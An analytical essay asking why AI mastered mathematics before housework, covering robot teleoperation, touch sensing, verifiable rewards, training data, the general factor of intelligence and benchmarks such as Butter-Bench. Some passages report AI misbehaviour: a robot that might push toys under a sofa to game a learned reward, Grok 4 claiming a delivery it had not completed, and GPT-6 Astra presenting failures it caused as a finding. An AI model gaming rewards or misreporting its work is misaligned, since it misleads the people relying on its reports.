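Around 2008, Eric Berger and Keenan Wyrobek at Stanford filmed their robot PR1 tidying a living room and unloading a dishwasher while a person operated it. It managed this with grippers that were crude by today's standards, so robot bodies capable of such chores have existed for almost two decades. More recently, Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, and people take over by remote control in many unusual cases. Rivière and Denain also mention a film of 1X's humanoid Neo watering plants,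 apparently under human control. If a person can finish a job by taking over the robot, its arms were evidently not what stopped it.

Collecting training data often tests what a robot's body can do under human control, though nobody scores the results. Engineers commonly have a person steer the robot through a task hundreds of times. If Physical Intelligence collected its data for the Robot Olympics this way, people had already opened the lock and made the sandwich with the same grippers that the robot later used autonomously, succeeding about half the time. But engineers may discard failed demonstrations, so the data wouldn't show how often the person failed. Sunday's data doesn't show whether a person could do the task with the robot's body, because its workers record their movements with special gloves and never operate the robot.

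Another way to separate body from control is to keep the robot the same and change only its software, as Figure did. Without Index, its robots failed in 385 of 420 trials, and with Index they failed in 183. A better-trained model eliminated more than half the failures without any change to the hands or sensors. Figure also found that the model's predictions of the robot's next movements improved steadily as the amount of Index data grew eightfold, though better predictions don't guarantee more finished chores. The remaining 183 failures could have come from the body or the control software, and the best way to find out would be to have a person operate the same robots in the same homes.

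The Robot Olympics also produced two failures caused by the robot's body rather than its control. One gold task was to hang up a dress shirt that started inside out, but the robot's gripper was too wide to fit into the sleeve, so more intelligence would not have helped. The other task was to peel an orange, which the gripper couldn't do on its own. The robot succeeded when Physical Intelligence gave it a metal tool, though Holson's rules didn't allow the tool.

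Most of the evidence suggests that control is the limit for towels, toys and beds. This makes the failures more relevant to intelligence than faults in the hands would be, but less than it may seem. Control includes knowing what a made bed looks like and deciding which corner to pull, but also closing the fingers at the right moment, which doesn't involve much understanding. In one of Figure's films, the robot missed the last toy, changed its angle and tried again, and Figure says it will walk around to the other side of a bed to fix a mistake. A robot that does this has apparently noticed what went wrong, even though its grip is unreliable. Waymo's cars at the closure, by contrast, handled the road well but didn't understand what the roadblock was for.

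### The sense of touch

In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that humanoid robots lack a humanlike sense of touch, which neither better software nor more video can supply. People handle things largely by touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Among other things, they detect the tiny vibrations of an object that is beginning to slip. At the time, Figure and Tesla were planning to teach their robots dexterity mainly from videos of people at work, which don't capture touch.

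Brooks argues that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and text only because people had already found ways to capture what matters in them. Before a speech recognition system learns from sound, for example, engineers usually cut it into short overlapping pieces and split these into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of work to keep speech intelligible over the telephone network. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record touch, store it and play it back. Brooks concludes that video alone is not the right data, however much of it a company collects. Some university researchers are trying to record touch as well. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached and moves the robot's fingers with their own, while sensors in its fingers and palm record what it touches. Brooks calls this a step beyond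 video but still far from capturing everything people do with their hands. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

Brooks's company builds wheeled robots for warehouses, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids, but his argument doesn't depend on that. His argument also fits most of the successes at home. He quotes Holson's explanation of why towels and T-shirts suit today's robots. The robot can pinch and pull the cloth without much force, it can see whether it has hold of it, and an error of one to three centimetres doesn't matter. Picking up toys and pulling a duvet straight are similar. Figure's 56% and Sunday's 99.1% therefore come from chores where Brooks would expect a lack of touch to matter least.

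The Robot Olympics are more of a problem for Brooks. He had cited Holson's challenges as things any eight-year-old could do and humanoids couldn't, and three months later Physical Intelligence's robots, which were not humanoids, had done many of them. Holson had called using a key "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". Brooks could fairly answer that a robot trained separately for each task, which then fails about half the time, doesn't have general dexterity. But he now has to argue from reliability and range, since the tasks turned out to be possible.

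Hardware makers are also adding touch. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* says the fingertip sensors and palm cameras on its newer robot, Figure 03, enable skills that were not possible before, such as picking out single pills. This supports Brooks's view that touch matters but weakens his forecast, because it suggests that companies can improve the sensors and the learning together. Figure could test how much the sensors contribute by having the same robot pick out pills with the sensors switched off.

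Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. She then tried again with her fingertips anaesthetised. She could still see, and could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, but she fumbled repeatedly, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and took about four times as long.

Her intelligence was the same both times, but if we had judged it by how fast she lit a match, we would have thought she had lost most of it. A robot that drops a match because it can't feel the match may be in the same position, and its failure would then be no better evidence of low intelligence than her slowness was.

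But she did light the match. When she couldn't get hold of one, she went back to the box, straightened the matches and tried again until she had one between her fingers. A robot with no sense of touch in its hands could do the same, and to learn about its intelligence, a tester should watch what it does after it drops the match.

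## Why AI mastered mathematics before housework

If most household failures come from control rather than the robot's body, it is odd that control has lagged so far behind mathematics, since neural networks learn both from examples and practice. Housework may take more intelligence than people think. Or mathematics may be much easier for a machine to practise and for its trainers to mark, in which case AI mastered it first more because of how companies train their systems than because it needs less intelligence.

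### How a model learns from a checker

Language models first learn to predict text, which teaches them to write things that look like proofs. To get correct proofs, companies add a stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a computer scores the model's attempts by checking them. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) lists this stage first among the year's notable changes.

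*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the procedure. The trainers have the model attempt a problem several times, and the attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A checker scores every attempt. For a proof in Lean, the score might be 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. The training program then adjusts the model slightly to make the words in successful attempts more probable and the words in failed ones less probable. It repeats this with a great many problems.

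A common version of the method, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's score, the mean and standard deviation are calculated from all the scores in the group, and A sets how strongly the program reinforces the attempt. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If seven succeed, each success gets only +0.38. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a routine one, and nobody has to specify what was good about it.

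*VeriGate* (2026) points out two weaknesses. The method reinforces every word of a correct solution equally, including the wasted steps. And if all eight attempts fail, they all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. So a model can't learn to prove the Riemann hypothesis by failing at it over and over. It has to practise on problems it sometimes solves and then apply what it learns to the harder one, and being able to check its answers doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

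### Why "the room is tidy" is harder to score

Training a robot in the same way requires a program that can check whether a room is tidy. Counting the toys in a basket is enough when toys are the only mess, as in Figure's trial. In a room where people live, the program also has to classify a half-finished jigsaw as clutter or someone's project, and family members may disagree about which it is.

*SOLE-R1* (2026) instead trains a model to estimate from video how much of a task a robot has completed, and uses that estimate as the robot's only reward. The model also learns by reinforcement, earning less reward the further its estimate is from the true progress. Because the model can still be wrong, a robot that practises against it thousands of times may learn to exploit its mistakes. For example, if the model judged a room by how much bare floor was visible, the robot might learn to push toys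 under the sofa.

Karpathy (2025) argues in *Verifiability* that this difference best predicts what AI will do well. In the 1980s, he writes, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify it exactly. Now it is whether a computer can verify the result, because then a neural network can practise. The system must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and be rewarded automatically for each one. Theorem-proving meets all three conditions. With bed-making, someone has to mess up the bed again after each attempt, an attempt takes minutes, and whether the corners of the duvet are neat enough is a matter of judgement.

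In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei states a similar idea: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI on it, and AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Wei considers a task more verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the scores have little noise. Mathematics does better than housework on these four criteria, but housework does better on a fifth, which is that scores should rank solutions by quality. The proof checker Lean rejects a proof with one bad step just as it rejects nonsense, while a robot that has put away twelve toys has clearly done better than one that has put away nine.

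I don't think checking can be the whole explanation, because some chores are easy to check, such as turning a key in a lock or opening a door. If checking were the only obstacle, robots should already do these reliably, but Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in only about half their attempts at a set of challenges that included both. Karpathy himself later said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggested using a panel of language models to judge writing. If so, progress depends on how much effort good checking takes and how many attempts a machine can make.

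### Keeping the one attempt that works

Some invented numbers show how much the rules for counting attempts matter. Suppose a prover has a 5% chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt. Its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Lean identifies the correct proof, so nobody needs to look at the others. Suppose a household robot does a chore with 20 steps and gets each step right 97% of the time. Every step has to succeed, so the robot finishes the chore in 0.97^20, or 54%, of its attempts.

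The prover looks nearly infallible and the robot mediocre, even though 95% of the prover's attempts fail and only 3% of the robot's steps do. If we swapped the rules, the prover would have to submit its first attempt and would succeed 5% of the time. The robot would get 100 tries at making the same bed and would almost certainly succeed at least once. To succeed 99% of the time under its original rules, the robot would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time, or make only about one error in 2,000 steps instead of one in 33.

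Both calculations are too simple. If the prover lacks an idea that the proof requires, all 100 attempts may fail for the same reason. The robot can often try again too, for example after failing to pick up a toy, though not after dropping a glass.

The proofs of 2026 varied widely in how much they relied on repeated attempts. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI ran up to 10,000 agents over 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). That is at most 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent. Almost all of the October results, however, came from one agent, which makes it less likely that the model succeeded through sheer number of tries. Still, a single agent can also drop a bad idea and start again without breaking anything. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for an average October result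 cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

### A hundred thousand years of text

The roboticist Ken Goldberg thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of data. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images that a large model learns from. The largest robot dataset reported by then, with both video and the robot's own movements, covered about one year.

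According to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Twenty trillion tokens is about 15 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without ever sleeping would take about 114,000 years to finish them.

The kind of training data may matter even more than the amount. A written proof is the finished work, so a model that reads it sees an example of what it has to produce, whereas text about housework only describes the work. Physical Intelligence notes that nobody posts instructions for moving your arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words.

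Engineers have usually filled the gap by teleoperation. Goldberg remarks that at the 2025 rate it would take 100,000 years to collect as much robot data as a chatbot learns from, but that rate was bound to rise, and companies have since started to record people instead of robots. In September 2026 Lightwheel released 100,000 hours of first-person video, including cleaning and tidying (Paxton, 2026, *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel*). In November NVIDIA released another 100,000 hours from a collection of a million hours, or about 114 years. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect ten million hours within two years using up to 600,000 people, and one clothing factory pays its workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to sew with cameras on their heads (易, 2026, *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*). At its present rate of growth, Figure's Index would reach 100,000 years in about 48 years.

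These recordings lack some of the information in robot data, though. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, explains that video of human hands shows what people intend and how they use objects, but not joint forces, touch or the limits of a particular gripper. NVIDIA also tracks the head and hands, which makes it easier to convert a person's movements into a robot's. Preparing the footage is also expensive. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an estimate of about 100 yuan to capture an hour and 500 to 700 to prepare it. At those prices, JD.com's ten million hours would cost six to eight billion yuan.

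Still, the recordings help. 易 reports that NVIDIA's robot model GR00T 2 learned from more than 400,000 hours of such recordings, and that its progress through a set of 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a robot learned from human video alone to walk through cluttered rooms to a named place, such as the fridge. Walking to a fridge doesn't require touch, so we would expect this kind of skill to carry over most easily. According to 腾讯科技, Helix 2.5, which learned from Index, also needed half as much data on the chores themselves as Figure's previous model to reach a similar success rate.

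The number of hours can be misleading. Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, had collected 22 years of data in four years of sorting packages, far more than the one-year collection, but its robots still only handle packages. A robot that has to work in any home needs varied data, so an hour in each of a thousand kitchens may be more useful than ten thousand hours in one.

### Simulation, speed and money

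A robot could in principle make up for missing data by practising in simulation, where it can make many attempts without breaking anything. Goldberg writes that this works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Grasping depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes with the microscopic surface of an object, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Mathematics avoids this problem because a proof that Lean accepts in training is also valid outside it.

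Robots learned to do backflips before they learned to fold towels, apparently because engineers could simulate backflips. This is some of the best evidence that ease of training explains the order of success, because people don't think either task takes more intelligence, and animals evolved locomotion long before skilled hands. The same pattern appears in work that involves no movement. Karpathy observes that AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, code and puzzles with correct answers, and more slowly in creative and strategic work.

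Robots also have much less time to compute each action. A robot that corrects its grip 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each correction, and the three hours of computing that went into an average October result would have to cover 540,000 of them. A system that needs ten seconds to work out how to save a slipping plate is too slow to save it. But lack of time can't be decisive by itself, because driving also happens in real time and AI drives well. Goldberg attributes Waymo's success partly to conventional engineering, to remote operators who help in unfamiliar situations, and to the data the cars collect as they drive. He recommends the same approach to other robot makers. His company sells robots built this way, and The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists about whether to rely on this approach or on collecting more data.

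In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) argues that AI's abilities depend on what the leading AI companies care about as well as on what they can verify. GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, which Karpathy attributes largely to the amount of chess in its training data, although some people took it as a sign of general progress.

Companies have spent money on robots too. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing for Helix, while the computing for the Navier–Stokes proof cost millions. This comparison is misleading, however, because OpenAI had already spent heavily on training its model to reason before using it on the proof. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes how three researchers prepared OpenAI's olympiad system in a final two-month sprint, using methods meant to improve reasoning in many fields. Mathematics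 benefits from almost everything that companies spend on language models, while robotics benefits from only part of it. This may be changing, since a startup that pays gig workers to film physical work told Fortune that its customers include three leading AI labs (Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

### What this does to the comparison

Suppose a pupil gets a thousand algebra exercises, each marked within a second, but only one pottery lesson, from a teacher who never comments on the pots. If she did brilliantly at algebra and badly at pottery, that wouldn't show that pottery takes more intelligence, and neither result would be a good measure of her general intelligence.

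If easy checking, attempts that are easy to repeat, and plentiful data explain most of why AI does mathematics better than housework, then the gap mostly reflects training. Neither the proofs nor the failed chores would directly measure an ability that the two kinds of task share, because each result depends on both what the system can learn and what its makers were able to teach it. The proofs are still evidence of intelligence to the extent that they went beyond the practice problems, and a robot's success in an unfamiliar home is evidence to the extent that the home differed from those in its training.

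### Whether a general learner would need so much help

A strong reply is that a shortage of data is an obstacle only to something that needs a lot of data. A five-year-old has been awake for roughly 24,000 hours, which is about as much experience as Index gains in half a day, yet she can put toys in a basket in a house she has never visited, without anyone giving her a reward function. On this view, the practical causes of the robots' difficulties show that the robots lack general intelligence.

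The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument about office work in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't have to practice every program they might use. Patel reasons that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

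I think this conclusion is hasty. Firms train their staff even though people are general learners, because training saves time. It saves far more with a model, since a company can teach it Excel once and copy it a million times. Practice on checkable tasks may also make a model better at learning other things. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in about half as many actions as a typical person, which would be surprising if training had given it only a collection of separate skills. The five-year-old also started with whatever evolution built into her brain.

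The reply also applies to mathematics. Someone who read for four hours a day for 50 years would get through about a billion words, so a model trained on 15 trillion words has processed as much text as nearly 14,000 such people. If needing that much help disqualifies the robots, it also counts against the systems that prove theorems, so it can't show that chores are the fairer test.

Researchers could test the two explanations by giving robots the plentiful data and automatic scoring that mathematics already has. If success in unfamiliar homes keeps rising as recordings, touch data and scoring improve, training was the main obstacle. If robots with a thousand times as much varied data still failed at any chore slightly different from those they had practised, something else would be missing. Figure's trial favours the first explanation so far, but it tested only chores the robots had practised.

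To remove the advantages AI has in mathematics, mathematicians could also invent a small theory with unfamiliar definitions, write 20 pages about it, and give the pages to a model and some graduate students, with no checker and one attempt each. If the model did as well as the students, that would show it can learn new mathematics from a few pages, though it would still have the advantage of training on an enormous amount of text.

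For physical tasks, the fairest comparison may be with a person who has never operated a robot, because that person also has to learn to control an unfamiliar body, with a clumsy gripper and a slightly delayed camera. Researchers could give the beginner and the AI the same robot and the same new chore, and count how many attempts each needs before succeeding nine times out of ten. If the beginner needs 20 attempts and the AI needs 20,000, it would be hard to keep attributing the AI's failures at housework to its training data. If they need about the same number, the AI's record at housework so far is very weak evidence about its intelligence.

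## Whether ability in one predicts ability in the other

Suppose researchers ran the experiments with the newly invented theory and the borrowed robot, and got fair scores for an AI system at mathematics and at chores. Neither score would measure general intelligence unless it also predicted how well the system did at other things. Psychologists have studied such predictions in people for more than a century, but for AI there are only a few years of data, nearly all from tests that a model answers by typing.

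### The general factor in people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed that a single variable, g (for "general intelligence"), affected scores on all the tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that later researchers found the same pattern across many sets of tests, populations and cultures.

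A correlation of 1 means one score predicts another perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means it doesn't help predict the other. Statisticians find the general factor by combining the test scores into the single number that accounts for the most variation between people. If there are k tests and every pair correlates at r, that number accounts for (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k of the variation. For ten tests that all correlate at 0.4, this is 46%, compared with 10% if the tests were unrelated. Krakauer puts the usual figure for people at 40% to 60%.

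Mathematics is closely tied to this factor. In 2007 Ian Deary and colleagues published a study of more than 70,000 English children who took reasoning tests at 11 and national exams at 16. General ability at 11 accounted for 59% of the variation in mathematics results (a correlation of about 0.77), but only 18% in art and design. Some of the tests at 11 used numbers, which probably raises the figure for mathematics a little.

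Dexterity is less closely tied to general ability than mathematical skill is. The US Employment Service used to test dexterity by having people turn pegs around and fit washers onto rivets. In the 1980s the psychologist John Hunter analysed results from more than 20,000 workers and found a correlation of about 0.35 between dexterity and general ability. If general ability were the only link between mathematics and dexterity, the two would correlate at roughly 0.77 × 0.35, or 0.27. Someone better at mathematics than 98% of people would then, on average, be more dexterous than about 70% of them.

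These figures concern differences between people, so they don't apply to skills that nearly every adult has, such as making a bed.

David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests, wanted them to cover both verbal and practical skills. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) quotes his 1939 argument that this would let examiners compare a person's facility with words and symbols to "his ability to manipulate objects". He had noticed that people of superior intelligence generally did better on the verbal part than on the practical part, while people of inferior intelligence generally did the opposite.

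Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistic from g as a cause. The correlations are well established, but they don't require a single underlying mental power. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that they could come from overlap. If the mind has 100 small, independent abilities and each test draws on 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25. Their scores will then correlate at about 0.5 (25 ÷ 50), although none of the abilities is general. Other psychologists think abilities help one another grow, as when a child who reads well learns more science. On either account, the correlation between two skills depends on what they share or how people acquire them, and both could differ in a machine.

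### Why machines need not follow the human pattern

Children spend years handling objects before they learn algebra, and they use the same brain for both. Engineers can build the two abilities separately. Claude, which has never had hands, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Figure's Helix 2.5 makes beds but contains no language model.

Correlations between AI models' scores are also harder to interpret. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Krakauer points out that the same problem arises with AI models, because early ones are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything. Models have also learned from much the same text, and companies tune them to do well on the best-known tests. Any of these could make scores rise together without one ability supporting another.

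### A general factor in language models

Language models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), examined 591 models on 12 tests and found that one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. The mathematics score correlated with that factor at 0.96, higher than any other score. If the factor is general intelligence, then mathematics is an almost perfect measure of it in these models.

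But Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor achievement. According to Krakauer, they thought it resembled accumulated knowledge and found little evidence of an ability to deal with new problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found an even stronger factor, accounting for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. It treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since many of them measure the same thing.

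Mathematics isn't central in every study. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models in which reasoning, including mathematical reasoning, formed a separate factor. Krakauer found signs that such a split may be growing. One factor accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024, which reason at length before they answer. This is weak evidence because the later group contained only four models, and with so few, the first factor must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random.

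None of the benchmarks Krakauer lists involves moving anything. WinoGrande, a larger set of pronoun puzzles like the Winograd schemas, comes fairly close to testing everyday knowledge of objects. Its correlation with a test of competition mathematics was 0.42, the lowest of the 28 correlations he considered robust, which averaged 0.82. Each correlation may rest on as few as five models, so the difference could be due to chance. The other studies also used tests designed for language models, so their results are compatible with mathematical ability strongly predicting performance on other tests with typed answers but only weakly predicting performance at housework.

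The best model in one subject isn't always the best in another, even when neither involves physical tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. However, both models were near the top in both subjects, so this is only a small departure from a general factor.

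To find out whether the general factor extends to physical tasks, researchers have to give the same models both kinds of test. In the trials with a simulated two-armed robot, GPT-5.5 succeeded less than 1% of the time and GPT-6 Astra, which is also much better at mathematics, succeeded 22% of the time. That fits a general factor, but Astra is also the newer model, and newer models could be better at both for separate reasons. A better comparison would use many models released at about the same time and check whether those that did best at mathematics also did best with the robot.

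### Directing a robot that needs no hands

If clumsy grippers and slow reactions cause most household failures, a language model should do much better when it only has to decide what a robot does next. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small wheeled robot that had a camera but no arms. The language model chose from simple commands, such as driving forward, taking a photo, going to a point on a map or messaging someone, and ordinary software did the driving.

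The model had to deliver butter, and five tasks each covered one part of the job. It had to find packages near the door, and recognise that the bag marked with a snowflake and the words "keep refrigerated" held the butter. It also had to notice that the recipient was no longer at their marked place and ask where they were, wait until someone confirmed taking the butter, and plan a long route in stages of four metres or less. A sixth task was to make a whole delivery within 15 minutes. Three people attempted the same tasks through a web page with the same commands, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

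The people succeeded 95% of the time on average, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-5 succeeded 30% of the time, although it had full marks in mathematics under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. One task was to notice that the person had gone and ask where they were, which the people always did and no model managed. In one run, Grok 4 reported that it had delivered the butter, then left for its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have picked the butter up.

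A better gripper wouldn't have prevented these failures, so they are much stronger evidence of a gap between mathematical and practical ability than a dropped towel is, especially since the same system did both kinds of task.

The exact scores are less reliable. Each model had five attempts at each task, so 40% means 12 successes out of 30. Claude Opus 4.1 guessed correctly which bag held the butter, but it turned too far while trying to get a better look, wrote "I'm lost!" and gave up, which counted as a failure. Sharrock and colleagues attribute its 60% success rate at planning a route to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls, and failed attempts sometimes left the robot round the corner and close enough to its goal. Waiting for confirmation is partly a matter of convention, and the human participants did it only 67% of the time.

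Gemini ER 1.5, a Gemini model that Google had trained further for robots, scored 27%, below the general Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this training didn't improve practical intelligence. That conclusion may be too strong, because Google hasn't specified which Gemini model it started from, and ER 1.5 responds about as fast as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

All these models are more than a year old. In Artificial Analysis's 2026 tests with a simulated humanoid, every model could walk the robot to its goal, so newer models probably have less trouble with navigation. Those tests didn't check whether a model would notice that somebody had left the room.

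### What robots gain from text and images

Another way to look for a link is to remove what a robot's model has learned from text and images and see what it can no longer do. Physical Intelligence did this with π0.5, a predecessor of the model that competed in the Robot Olympics. The full version was trained on about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks, data from other kinds of robot, and web data. The web data was captioned pictures, questions about pictures, and pictures with labelled objects.

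Physical Intelligence trained further versions without some of this material and told each one to put particular objects away. Its paper *π0.5* (2025) gives the results below. "Right object" is how often the robot went for the object in the instruction, and "put away" is how often it got the object to the right place.

| Training data | Familiar kinds: right object | Familiar kinds: put away | Unfamiliar kinds: right object | Unfamiliar kinds: put away |
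|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| No data from fixed robots in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

Without web data, π0.5 did as well as before with familiar kinds of object but noticeably worse with unfamiliar ones. The pictures and captions may have taught it what things are called and what they look like. Removing the data from other robots at work hurt its performance more in every column of the results.

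The company's technical paper, also called *π0.5* (2025), reports that leaving out the web data made no significant difference on whole chores, such as making a bed. Each version had only ten attempts per chore, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Web data did help when the model had to choose its own next step, such as picking up a pillow to start cleaning a bedroom. Yet the worst results of all the arrangements tried came when the steps were chosen by GPT-4, which had learned from far more text but had no robot training. Even a human expert choosing the steps did slightly worse than π0.5 did by itself. Knowing about bedrooms is apparently not enough to direct a robot well, and knowing what the robot can do may also help.

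The experiment probably understates how much robots gain from text and images. Models like π0.5 start from a vision-language model, so the version "without web data" had already learned a lot from the web before its robot training began. The results show that knowledge about objects, learned from captions and labelled pictures, carries over to robots, but they don't show that skill at proving theorems does.

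Researchers could test for a link directly by training one copy of a model further on mathematics and another on an equal amount of ordinary text. They would then give both copies the same robot training and compare them at chores in unfamiliar homes. If the copy trained on mathematics did better, that would establish a causal link between the two abilities, which correlations between benchmarks cannot do.

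### Seeing and judging

When no robot is involved, today's models do very well on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants. When a model had to be right consistently across variants and repeated tries, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

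Mitchell's warning that success may not carry over even between similar problems therefore still applies, but to a fairly small share of cases. The test also exaggerates how often this happens, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five somewhat older models had got wrong.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. Long reasoning is a large part of how models became good at mathematics. If it does little for visual perception, progress in mathematics may not carry over well to tasks that begin with looking at a messy room.

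*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) supports this with harder questions about everyday scenes. One shows a long library shelf and asks whether two more books would fit. The existing gaps have enough room, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered that there was too little space on each of three attempts, according to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). Across 24 models and 522 questions, 53% of the failures came from misreading what was visible, 41% from wrong inferences about what the scene implied, and only 5% from abstract reasoning. These figures suggest that perfect abstract reasoning would prevent only one failure in twenty, but they may understate the models' weakness in it, because a model that misread the picture might also have reasoned badly if it had read the picture correctly.

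Models aren't worse than people at every spatial task, though. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about how a scene would look after something had moved. On questions such as which object would then be closer, GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2% of the time and people 87.2%. On questions about whether something fell within a given distance, Astra scored 85.6% and people 71.3%. People often gave the answer that had been correct before the movement. The comparison is only indicative because Astra and the people answered different subsets of the questions, but it makes a general lack of spatial ability an unlikely explanation for the library shelf.

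Office work shows a different gap. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected any of this work, or asked for changes, if an employee had handed it in.

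The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that took judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the models it was testing to so little text that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. If skill at finding errors carries over from mathematics to experiments, a system that can help check the Navier–Stokes proof should be able to spot that mistake. Lean would have rejected a faulty step in a proof, but nothing in the experiment caught this one.

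Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. So models with similar scores across a broad set of tests can still perform very differently at work. Most adults couldn't do Epoch's work either, so these results are stronger evidence that mathematical ability doesn't predict research judgement than that the models lack general intelligence.

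### How far a theorem and a failed chore should move an estimate

Bayes' rule can combine such evidence, given the probabilities. All the numbers below are invented. "Generally capable" here means able to do nearly everything an ordinary adult can, including chores if the system has a workable body.

If we think a system has a 20% chance of being generally capable, the odds are 1 to 4. Suppose it then proves a famous theorem, and that a generally capable system with the same training would have had a 30% chance of doing so, while a system without general capability would have had a 10% chance. The proof is three times as likely if the system is generally capable, so it triples the odds to 3 to 4, a chance of about 43%.

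The same system then takes control of a household robot and fails to make a bed. Suppose a generally capable system would fail 40% of the time, because the robot's body is unfamiliar and clumsy, and any other system would fail 80% of the time. With these numbers, the failure halves the odds to 3 to 8, a chance of 27%, and nearly cancels out the effect of the theorem.

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

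| Changed assumption | Chance after the theorem | Chance after the failed chore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 27% |
| Systems without general capability prove the theorem 30% of the time | 20% | 11% |
| Systems without general capability prove the theorem 1% of the time | 88% | 79% |
| Generally capable systems fail the chore 5% of the time | 43% | 4% |
| Generally capable systems fail the chore 80% of the time | 43% | 43% |

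The final estimate depends most on how often a system without general capability would prove the theorem. Changing that assumption from 30% to 1% raises the estimate from 11% to 79%. People who think a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would establish general capability are in effect assuming a rate near 1%, while those who think it shows nothing about other abilities are assuming one near 30%. The starting estimate has a smaller effect. Raising it from 20% to 50% would give a final estimate of 60%.

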